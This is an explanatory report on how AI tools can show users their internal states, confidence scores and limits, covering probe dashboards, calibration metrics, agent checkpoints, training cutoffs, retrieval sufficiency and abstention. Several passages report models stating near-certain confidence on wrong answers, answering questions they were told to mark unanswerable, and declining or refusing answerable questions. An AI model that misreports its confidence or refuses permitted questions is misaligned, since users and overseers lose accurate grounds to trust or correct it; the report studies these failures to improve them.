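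Part of the reason is that the software needs access to the model's activations, so all three interfaces for lay users run on open-weight models that the researchers hosted themselves. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested in 2023 that providers could return readings of the model's internal state through their APIs, so that each organization deploying a model could decide how to display them. Weak demand may also be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues cite research in which lay users generally preferred signals about confidence and context to an account of the model's internals.

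### Can an accurate reading still mislead?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Huang and colleagues give the example of a system that screens job applications. Its activations may encode an applicant's gender, but that doesn't mean gender affected the recommendation. Showing "female" beside a rejection could lead readers to assume that gender affected the decision.

The usual reply is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, as Chen and colleagues did. Their results show that the model's internal representation of the user can affect its answers. They are weaker evidence that this representation affected any particular answer, because a change of strength 8 in ten layers may move the activations further than an ordinary conversation would. The readings on the screen also came from the reading probes, which were less effective at changing answers than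 the control probes. TalkTuner's buttons partly make up for this, because a user who gets the same answer with gender set to male and to female has some reason to think that gender didn't affect it.

Labels can also mislead, because a designer has to name each direction and the name may suggest more than the direction measures. On Karny and colleagues' charts, the opposite of "sycophantic" is "honest," so a person could easily read a high honesty score as a sign that the answer is true, when it may mean only that the model isn't flattering anyone. Chen and colleagues dropped a "non-binary" category early in their work because the data and the probes mixed up gender identity and sexual orientation, an error that users would not have known about from seeing the label.

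Descriptions in full sentences can also mislead people. Huang and colleagues warn that phrases such as "the model believes" encourage people to see intentions in a statistical pattern, and they recommend computational terms instead. Viégas and Wattenberg preferred plain dials and gauges to cartoon faces for similar reasons.

The comparison with early instruments excuses some of these errors but not others. Users can see that a gauge is unreliable when it fluctuates, but a steady reading with the wrong label gives them no warning. Internal signs that a model doesn't know an answer would be more useful to an operator than any personality score, but they would also need testing against real answers before anyone labeled them "uncertain."

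### Inferences about people

A chatbot can infer things about its users that they never told it. In the TalkTuner study, seven of the 19 participants worried about their privacy, some because companies might use the guesses for advertising. Five were uncomfortable seeing the guesses at all. One pointed out that a poor person might find it unpleasant to have to set their own status to "low" by hand.

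The main argument for showing the guesses is that the model makes them whether or not users can see them. One participant said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it." Several participants appreciated that the dashboard revealed a privacy problem they would otherwise have missed.

That argument is strongest when the display describes the person reading it. In a benefits office, a clerk might paste an applicant's letter into the chatbot and see an estimate of the applicant's education or income. The applicant never agreed to this and can't correct the estimate. Once the software has turned scattered activations into a readable label, the office can also store, search and share it. Huang and colleagues argue that people should have the right to see, correct, delete and transfer such data.

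Viégas and Wattenberg accept that some useful readings should stay hidden. A coding assistant might accurately estimate a programmer's skill, but seeing the estimate would reassure some programmers and insult others. They suggest asking whether each reading is true, necessary and kind. Showing a guess about the applicant's income would be unnecessary for most questions put to an office chatbot. An auditor can use invented applicants to check whether the guess is changing the answers.

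## Where does a confidence score come from, and what does it mean?

An operator is more likely to see a percentage beside an answer than a reading of the model's activations. Software can get that percentage from the probabilities of the words in the answer, from the confidence the model states, or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked the question again. These methods can produce widely different percentages for the same answer.

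### Token probability

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a total probability of only 36%. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean:

$$s = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T)^{1/T}$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_T$ are the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens. In the example, $s$ is 95%, and it would stay at 95% if the answer were twice as long.

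The geometric mean can hide one doubtful word, though. Suppose 19 of the 20 tokens have a probability of 99% and the last one, which completes a year, has a probability of 30%. The geometric mean is still 93%, even though the model was close to guessing the year, which is what the reader wanted to know.

A low score may also have nothing to do with the fact in question, because token probability measures how likely the exact text was, given everything before it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of "Paris," "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris." A model that would name Paris every time still divides its probability among these wordings, so any one of them can score low.

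### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage, either in the same message as the question or in a separate message after the answer. This works with any chatbot, even if its maker doesn't release token probabilities.

As with citations that a model writes itself, nothing forces the number to match the token probabilities or the facts. Small models often give nearly the same number every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time and got 57.2% of the answers right.

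A confidence score also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. They kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence, for example by asking how likely the answer was to be wrong. Depending on the model and the wording, the scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80%. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning would therefore have changed which answers a tool flagged as below 80%.

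### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Because software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, the same question can produce different answers. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the one on the screen:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{repeated answers that match}}{\text{repeated answers}}$$

The software needs a rule for what counts as a match. Suppose a model is asked "Where was Claude Shannon born?" ten times and answers "Petoskey" five times, "Petoskey, Michigan" three times and "Gaylord" twice. These are three different answers if the software compares the exact text, but only two if it compares meaning, since eight of the ten replies name Petoskey.

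Semantic entropy, which Lin and colleagues credit to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), groups the replies by meaning and then measures how spread out they are. The simplest version is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of replies in group $c$. The result is 0 when every reply means the same thing and about 2.3 when ten replies all differ. For the Shannon replies, it is 1.03 with the groups based on exact wording and 0.50 with the groups based on meaning. Semantic entropy therefore deals with the problem of "Paris" and "It's Paris," but it requires several answers to each question and some way to judge which of them mean the same.

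Both measures show how consistent a model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it learned a false fact in training, it will usually repeat that fact when asked again. Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times. For four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, all three extra answers repeated the error.

Disagreement can be misleading as well. Someone who asks when applications close may get two dates because the agency runs two programs. Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question, as in this case, from uncertainty caused by a gap in the model's knowledge. A good tool would ask which program the user means in the first case and search in the second. A single score doesn't indicate which response is needed.

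### Calibration and ranking

To find out whether a score is any use, researchers collect answers that they can mark as right or wrong and compare the marks with the scores. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of right answers at every level:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of scores is from this ideal. Software sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

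$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \, \lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average score. An ECE of 0.10 means that the scores are off by ten percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

AUROC measures ranking instead. Here it is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

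$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \Pr(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

A score can be perfect on one of these measures and poor on the other. Suppose two tools give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong.

| | Score for the seven right answers | Score for the three wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
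| Tool B | 30% | 10% | 0.52 | 1.0 |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer a confidence score of 70% and 70% of the answers are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the same constant score to illustrate that calibration alone doesn't identify the errors. All 21 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random scores. An operator with time to check three answers can't use the scores to choose which ones.

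Tool B's percentages are far too low, but an operator who checks the three lowest scores will find all three errors. Its developer could correct the percentages by testing the tool and replacing each score with the measured accuracy of answers that received it. This correction can't help Tool A separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score.

### Which score ranks answers best?

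On the 99 trivia questions, stated confidence ranked answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement among three extra answers scored 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors. Three extra answers also allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties.

Cacioli's results for the small Gemma model point the other way. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. A score based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701, and a linear probe on its activations reached 0.805. The activations evidently contained information about which answers were right that the model's stated confidence didn't reflect.

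Training can move some of that information into the stated number. Cacioli had Gemma answer 2,000 questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct. The planned version failed because it left out the questions Gemma usually got wrong, so the training data had hardly any examples of low confidence. A second version, which Cacioli added after seeing that result, kept those questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. But the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, its "95%" answers were right only 77% of the time, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points.

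### The same answers in different prompts

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether token probability or stated confidence is better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the result can depend on what text comes before the answer when software reads the token probabilities, a detail many studies treat as minor.

Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, which gives 20 combinations. They asked each model a question and requested its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed while changing the prompt before the answer. For each prompt, they computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

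| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, followed by "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question with a request for a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original request for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, because nothing about it had changed. Stated confidence therefore looked better than token scores read after the bare question, but worse than those read after the original prompt. In all 20 combinations, the token score ranked answers better after the original prompt than after the bare question. This made the token score the better signal instead of stated confidence in 13 combinations, and the statistical intervals support that change in 8 of them.

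How the model words its answer probably explains much of this. After a bare question, a model might well start with a full sentence, so a short answer such as "Paris" gets a low probability even if the model would have named Paris anyway. Once the prompt asks for a short guess, the remaining differences in probability have more to do with which answer is right. The ablation fits this explanation, since asking for a short guess accounted for most of the improvement and asking for a probability had almost no effect on ranking.

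ECE alone would not have shown the change, because it measures the size of the error and not its direction. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the token score's ECE was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt, even though the scores went from too low in 18 combinations to too high in all 20.

Kim and Kang found the same effect in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. When the models chose from lettered options, which leave little room for different wordings, the effect on AUROC was much smaller and never changed which signal was better. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering. If a model reasons first, its reasoning trace may already contain the answer, which could push the probability of repeating that answer close to 100% whether or not it is right.

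In another test of stated confidence, Kim and Kang supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability. The model assigned a correct answer just 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong one. Writing a correct answer in the dataset's main form instead of an accepted alternative made a bigger difference, 11.4 points.

### Choosing a number to display

Designers who want to show a confidence score should therefore test it with the product's real prompt, including any hidden instructions. A threshold from a published experiment may be useless there. The average token score was 0.149 after one prompt and 0.732 after another, so a rule that hides answers below 50% would probably hide most answers after the first prompt and show most after the second. Kim and Kang also warn that a correction fitted in one context doesn't carry over to another, so designers have to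 repeat the test if they rewrite the prompt.

The test needs a few hundred real questions with known answers. The designer checks AUROC first, because a score that can't rank right answers above wrong ones isn't worth displaying beside each answer. If the ranking is good, the designer can convert the raw score into the percentage of answers with similar scores that were right. For example, if 55% of answers with a token score between 70% and 80% turn out to be right, the screen should show 55% for answers in that range.

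Without such a test, the label should describe only what the software measured. For example, it can say "The model gave this answer in 4 of 5 tries," which is accurate even if the answer is wrong, but those five tries can't establish that the answer is "80% likely to be correct."

Computation and access also limit the choice of method. Token probability adds almost no computation, but the deploying organization needs an interface that returns it. Stated confidence is available from any chatbot and adds only a few tokens. Sampling agreement multiplies the computation for each answer by the number of tries.

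### How well calibrated are current models?

Much of the research on confidence uses small open-weight models, which may be a poor guide to commercial chatbots. The most recent figures for large models come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a single-author study from the company Toryx. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The documents were in a folder that held either only those needed for the answer or many irrelevant ones as well. Five of the six models also took a separate, easier quiz on reading charts.

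The table gives the average stated confidence, then the share of answers that were right. Some averages are calculated from the published breakdown, which leaves out four full-folder answers for which Fable 5 stated no confidence.

| Model | Chart quiz | Relevant documents only | Full folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.9 / 97.1% | 98.5 / 82.9% | 97.7 / 78.9% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.3 / 97.1% | 91.8 / 89.4% | 88.2 / 77.9% |

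GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence stayed near 98 while its accuracy fell from 97% to 79%. On the chart quiz alone, it would have looked almost perfectly calibrated. Sánchez describes Fable 5 as much closer to calibrated. That is fair for the middle column, but Fable 5's average confidence also hardly changed, and it was underconfident about the charts and overconfident about the full folder.

Fable 5's individual scores were more useful. With the full folder, its answers were right 89% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90 or more and 62% of the time when it stated less. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90 or more for 118 of its 123 answers, so its scores give an operator very little basis for sorting the answers, although only one of the other five was right.

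These figures probably overstate the overconfidence. The grading software marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million." Under the original grading, the six models gave confidence scores of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers to the full-folder questions. Under a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%. The sample is also small, since the 123 answers per condition come from the same 41 questions.

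Other recent tests confirm how much calibration depends on the questions. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had an ECE of 0.027 on chemistry questions, while many other leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were almost always highly confident. Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions written to be hard to judge, such as one about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. ECE across the 15 models in that test ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.053.

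Opus 4.6 did far worse on the much harder questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the benchmark lists the model's calibration error as 46% and its accuracy as about 34%. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, calculates this error from root-mean-square gaps, so it isn't directly comparable with ECE. Mistakes in the exam's answer key may also have inflated it. But the difference between 3% and 46% is too large for the formula alone to explain. High confidence scores deserve the most suspicion on questions unlike those in the test.

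High confidence scores can be more accurate from one leading model than from another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on mathematical proofs and found that none was well calibrated overall. At the highest confidence level, however, calibration error was under 1% for GPT-5.2 and 12% for Gemini 3.1.

There is much less evidence on token probabilities for closed models. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.626 for GPT-5.5 on a task about social-science research. Getting the probabilities required turning off the model's reasoning, so the result may not apply to normal use.

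An operator usually can't look these figures up in a model's documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results for any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did include some and described how training on human feedback had affected the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers improve what they measure. Most benchmarks also give the same zero for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

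### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A single percentage for a long answer could mean either the chance that everything in the answer is right or the share of its claims that are right. If an answer contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

The alternative is to score each claim. The model can write its answer as a list of short claims with a confidence score for each, or software can split a finished answer into claims and score them. To score a claim by sampling agreement, software would generate several complete answers and count how many contain the claim.

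Meyer and colleagues tried the first approach with DeepSeek Flash, which wrote five claims about each of 20 people. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia, and the researchers checked every claim it marked as contradicted. After that check, there were 83 supported claims, 5 contradicted ones and 12 that the articles neither supported nor contradicted. The average stated confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. With only five contradicted claims, that difference is weak evidence, and one of the five had a confidence of at least 90%.

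Checking the claims was also difficult. Sonnet 5 initially labeled 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those labels. Anyone who tests claim-level confidence with an automatic checker could end up measuring the checker's mistakes.

Claims in the same answer also depend on one another. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, the birthplace, employer and date of death may all be wrong. An operator who sees three scores of 90% could easily mistake them for three independent reasons to trust the biography.

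### Confidence over many steps

The same dependence causes more trouble for agents, which carry out a task in many steps. A grant-writing agent might find the right program, look up the rules, fill in the form and submit it. Because these steps depend on each other, multiplying their separate confidence scores can give the wrong confidence for the whole run.

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why that fails. Suppose a task has two steps, and each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both. Multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps succeed when the coin lands heads and fail when it lands tails, the whole task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the task never succeeds. In general,

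$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = \Pr(\text{1 succeeds}) \times \Pr(\text{2 succeeds}) + \text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The covariance at the end describes how the two outcomes vary together, which the scores for the separate steps don't reveal. In the grant example, choosing the wrong program would spoil every later step, so the failures would come together.

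It can even be hard to say what a step's confidence refers to. An agent's search may fail and then succeed when repeated, so the first failure doesn't matter. A step may also go wrong because a website returns an outdated page, which the model's probabilities can't be expected to reflect. Sampling agreement takes a lot of computation because it requires repeating the whole run, and repeating a real run could mean submitting the same form several times. Two runs can also reach the same result through different actions, so software would need a way to determine which actions count as equivalent.

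Lin and colleagues propose scoring the whole run at several checkpoints. At each checkpoint $t$, the agent's estimate $\hat{R}_t$ of eventual success should match how often runs with that estimate succeed:

$$\Pr(\text{task succeeds} \mid \hat{R}_t = r) = r \quad \text{for each } t$$

In tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging across checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, which is why the formula applies to each checkpoint separately.

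Someone supervising an agent needs more than an accurate chance of failure to decide whether to step in. The decision depends on how much better the outcome would be if someone intervened now instead of letting the agent continue, which Lin and colleagues call the intervention advantage. An agent with a 70% chance of success can carry on if it is about to save a draft, but it should probably wait for a person to check if it is about to submit the application.

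## How can a tool show that a question is outside what it handles well?

A confidence score describes a single answer, while model fit is how well the question suits the model. A model might state 95% confidence in an answer about Estonian inheritance law even though nobody has checked its scores against graded answers in that field. The answer may well be right, but there is no evidence that answers in that field with a 95% score are correct 19 times out of 20.

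Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems and state its confidence. Each response earned

$$\text{reward} = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and only 0.01 at 10%.

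This kind of training can reward only the confidence scores that the model produces, and Qwen initially stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of its responses. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on examples with a wide range of scores. For instance, if Qwen had solved a problem in 30% of its tries, they gave its correct solutions a target confidence of 65% and its wrong ones 15%.

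They tested the model with and without this stage on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight sets of other questions, mostly trivia, multi-step fact questions and reading comprehension. The model answered each question several times, and its score was the average confidence it stated for its most common answer. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Training | Mathematics | Other questions |
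|---|---|---|
| Without the added stage | 17.62 | 30.53 |
| With the added stage | 9.67 | 18.19 |

Even with the added stage, the scores were about as far off on the other questions as they had been on mathematics without it. Someone who knew only the mathematics figure would have trusted the model's confidence about trivia too much.

The other questions were also harder. Without the added stage, the model's most common answer was right 71% of the time in mathematics and 45% elsewhere. The results were different on two datasets of equal difficulty, AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition) and MuSiQue (whose questions require combining several facts). The model's single answers were right about 48% of the time on both. Its ECE was lower on MuSiQue, at 15 against 23. But its AUROC was 0.94 on AIME and 0.66 on MuSiQue, so its confidence was much less useful for identifying wrong answers on the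 unfamiliar material.

### The date at which training data ends

The training cutoff is the easiest of a chatbot's limits to publish. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but considers the model's knowledge most extensive and reliable only through January 2025.

A model's stated training cutoff may not match what it retains. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in their scores. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its scores dropped in September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had a stated cutoff of January 2025, but its average score fell from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 for events after February 2023, and to 0.05 for events after December 2024. A notice based on the stated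 cutoff would not flag a question about mid-2024, although Claude Sonnet 4 declined or dodged nearly half the questions about events between those two dates.

The measured date also depends on the questions. For Llama 3.3, it was October 2023 with the news questions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,226 US financial facts, such as inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before Meta's stated cutoff.

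Models can also contain information about events after their stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats the release date as the strict limit, but an updated system prompt can supply facts from after that date.

A stated training cutoff helps only if someone notices that the question is time-sensitive. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required intervention. The model relied on less protective US standards and didn't mention that 15 µg/dL had become the EU's limit in February 2024. Nothing in such a question would prompt the user to think about dates.

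### Whether the search found enough

Search can supply newer information, but the software returns the best-matching passages even if none contains the answer, and it doesn't necessarily signal that it has failed. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, describe someone asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. The search finds one passage that names the director and another about an award the film won in 2019. Both are relevant, but neither gives his birth year.

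Researchers told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" to questions that the passages didn't answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of those questions. They also refused up to 30% of the questions that the passages did answer.

The paper's alternative is a separate program that runs before the model answers. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the whole set sufficient. Given sufficient and insufficient versions of the same test case, the program scored the sufficient one higher 84% of the time on average, and 68% on the worst of six datasets. A frontier model averaged 78%. A live tool has only one set of passages, so it needs a fixed passing score that works across different questions, which these comparisons don't provide.

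Easy tests make detectors of unanswerable questions look better than they are. A method that counts how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 99% when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 57%, near chance, when annotators had written them about the passage.

Telling a model to use only the passages it is given can make it decline questions it could otherwise answer. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model with this instruction was given true but off-topic passages and declined in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. A reply of "not enough information" may therefore reflect the search results rather than the model's knowledge.

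A search that requires particular words fails more visibly than one that can return loosely related text, because it can come back empty. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) compared the two after removing the passages needed for the answers. Requiring particular words raised refusals from 76.7% to 82.8% and cut wrong, unsupported answers from 12.8% to 8.3%.

### Rare and invented terms

Software can also estimate how far a question is from known data. One rough measure is how often the question's terms appear in a large collection of text.

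Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, made up more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry," and checked that none appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They counted any reply that didn't decline as an error. Models' rates of declining on invented terms had a correlation of 0.76 with their rates on rare real terms, which had at most 15 matches, and 0.32 with their rates on common terms. Models seem to treat rare terms much like nonexistent ones, which gives a tool some reason to warn when a term is rare.

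Word counts can't detect a hard question asked in everyday language, such as which of two separated parents may claim a tax credit. They can also flag a familiar term just because it's misspelled.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model goes along with a made-up term. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether invented terms existed, it accepted 3% of them, but it supplied an answer for 35% when asked what they meant. An operator who doubts a term should first ask whether it exists.

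A model's specialist label is weak evidence that it can handle a question well. MedGemma, a medical model, answered 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for its general counterpart. But the medical model BioMistral did worse than its general version, answering 76% compared with 67%, and so did the legal model SaulLM, answering 90% compared with 64%.

### Whether the model knows what it knows

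Qian and colleagues tested the simplest approach, which is to ask the model. For each financial fact, the model picked a value and either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value." The researchers compared these claims with the model's accuracy when it only had to pick the value. Guessing would get about 27% right.

| Model | Right overall | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it denied knowing |
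|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5's claims to know were reliable, but its denials were not. For Qwen3-8B, neither meant much.

GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct value, 55.51, from four options. Such denials are less strange than they look, since a person might also recognize a number in a list without being able to recall it. The test doesn't show whether GPT-5 could have produced 55.51 without the list.

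The claims also depend on instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a past date, the share of answers it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. A hidden instruction could therefore change whether an "I don't know" notice appears without changing what the model can answer.

Researchers have also looked for internal features that separate known names from unknown ones. Jung and Gonen cite one such study, *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando and colleagues (2025). But a model can recognize a name without being able to answer the question. A model trained on a great deal of text about Claude Shannon may still have to guess the name of his primary school.

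### Declining to answer

A tool can decline for several reasons, and the operator needs to know which one applies. The prompt in *Know2Guess* (2026) makes the model choose between answering, declining because it doesn't know, and refusing because of a safety policy. A question may also have no answer, as when someone asks why an agency abolished a fee that it still charges. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats whether a question can be answered separately from whether the model's answer is correct. A clerk might look elsewhere if the model doesn't know the answer, but would have to correct the question if it has no answer.

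Developers can train models to decline questions, but *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this training can leave models too cautious or too ready to answer. Jung and Gonen found that the models that declined most often when asked about invented terms also tended to decline more often when asked about common real ones. They also checked 64 replies in which a model declined, and 11 still contained false claims about related subjects.

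Software can instead withhold every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, which is called selective answering. Two ratios describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers shown}}{\text{questions asked}}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers shown}}{\text{answers shown}}$$

Suppose a tool answers 100 test questions and gets 76 right. The figures are invented.

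| Lowest confidence shown | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 24 | 24% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 17 | 19% | 3 |
| 70% | 70% | 8 | 11% | 14 |
| 90% | 40% | 2 | 5% | 38 |

Raising the threshold to 90% removes 22 of the 24 errors but also withholds half of the right answers. The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether someone else can handle the questions the tool declines.

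The trade-off also depends on how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that two models with 90% accuracy aren't interchangeable if only one usually gives its wrong answers lower confidence scores. That model can avoid most of its errors by declining a few questions, while the other has to decline many. An accuracy-rejection curve shows this difference by plotting accuracy on the questions answered against the share declined.

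A small test can make a threshold look safer than it is. If 2 of 40 answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues used half of each question set to find the lowest threshold that kept the error rate within a limit with 95% certainty, then measured coverage on the other half.

In mathematics, with a limit of 10%, the model could answer 31% of questions without the added training stage and 63% with it. Perfect ranking would have allowed it to answer 82%. On the other questions, no threshold met even a 20% limit without the added stage, so the model could answer none of them. With the added stage, it could answer 20% of them at that limit.

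Guarantees of this kind assume exchangeability, which roughly means that the test questions and later questions come from the same mix. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* warns that its own error limits depend on this assumption. If a threshold was tested on mathematics questions, its guarantee doesn't cover tax questions.

### Which questions count as similar?

The most direct evidence of whether a tool suits a question is its measured accuracy on questions of the same kind, but someone has to decide what counts as the same kind (the reference-class problem). Wang and colleagues' model, before the added stage, averaged 44% on the eight non-mathematics sets, but its accuracy ranged from 21% on PopQA, which tests recall of often obscure facts, to 81% on DROP, which supplies a passage to read.

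Suppose a tool is advertised as "92% correct on tax questions," and a user asks it about a foreign pension in the year she moved abroad. The tool could show her three different figures from its test records, which are again invented.

| Questions counted as similar | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All tax questions | 920 of 1,000 | 92% |
| Foreign income | 22 of 50 | 44% |
| Foreign pensions in the year of a move | 3 of 4 | 75% |

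The first figure mostly reflects easier questions. The last comes from the questions most like hers, but 3 out of 4 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 19% to 99%. The middle figure is probably the most useful, because foreign income is much closer to her problem than tax in general, and 50 questions are enough to show that the tool struggles with it. Her question also belongs to other classes, such as questions about this year's law, and the tool's accuracy may be different for those. No formula determines which class is right, and a vendor has an incentive to pick one that makes the tool look accurate.

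A high score may also require little knowledge. In Qian and colleagues' data, the Federal Reserve left its target rate unchanged in 78% of months, so a program that always answered "unchanged" would score 78%. The researchers gave increases, cuts and unchanged months equal weight, which lowers that program's score to 33%. Accuracy varied by subject. GPT-5 got 76% of all facts right but 59% of share prices.

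A display could address much of this by naming a type of question and stating how many the tool answered correctly in testing, as in "This version answered 22 of 50 test questions about foreign income correctly." The user could then judge whether her question is of that type.

### A document or a notice beside the answer

Companies usually publish information about a chatbot's strengths and limits outside the chat. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 as the training data cutoff for Claude Fable 5 and warns that models may not know about later events. The company's model comparison page for developers refers readers to another page, the Transparency Hub, for the cutoffs. There, Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A benefits clerk can't tell from that description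 whether the data included her city's rules.

A static document is still useful because an auditor can read it before anyone relies on the tool, and it has room for test methods and accuracy figures on many kinds of question. But it is the same for every question, so the operator has to find it and work out which part applies.

A tool can show that a question is outside what it handles well by putting a notice beside the answer, such as "This rule may have changed since January 2026, when the model's training data ends. The tool did not search for updates." The facts in the notice depend on the same testing and records as those in the document.

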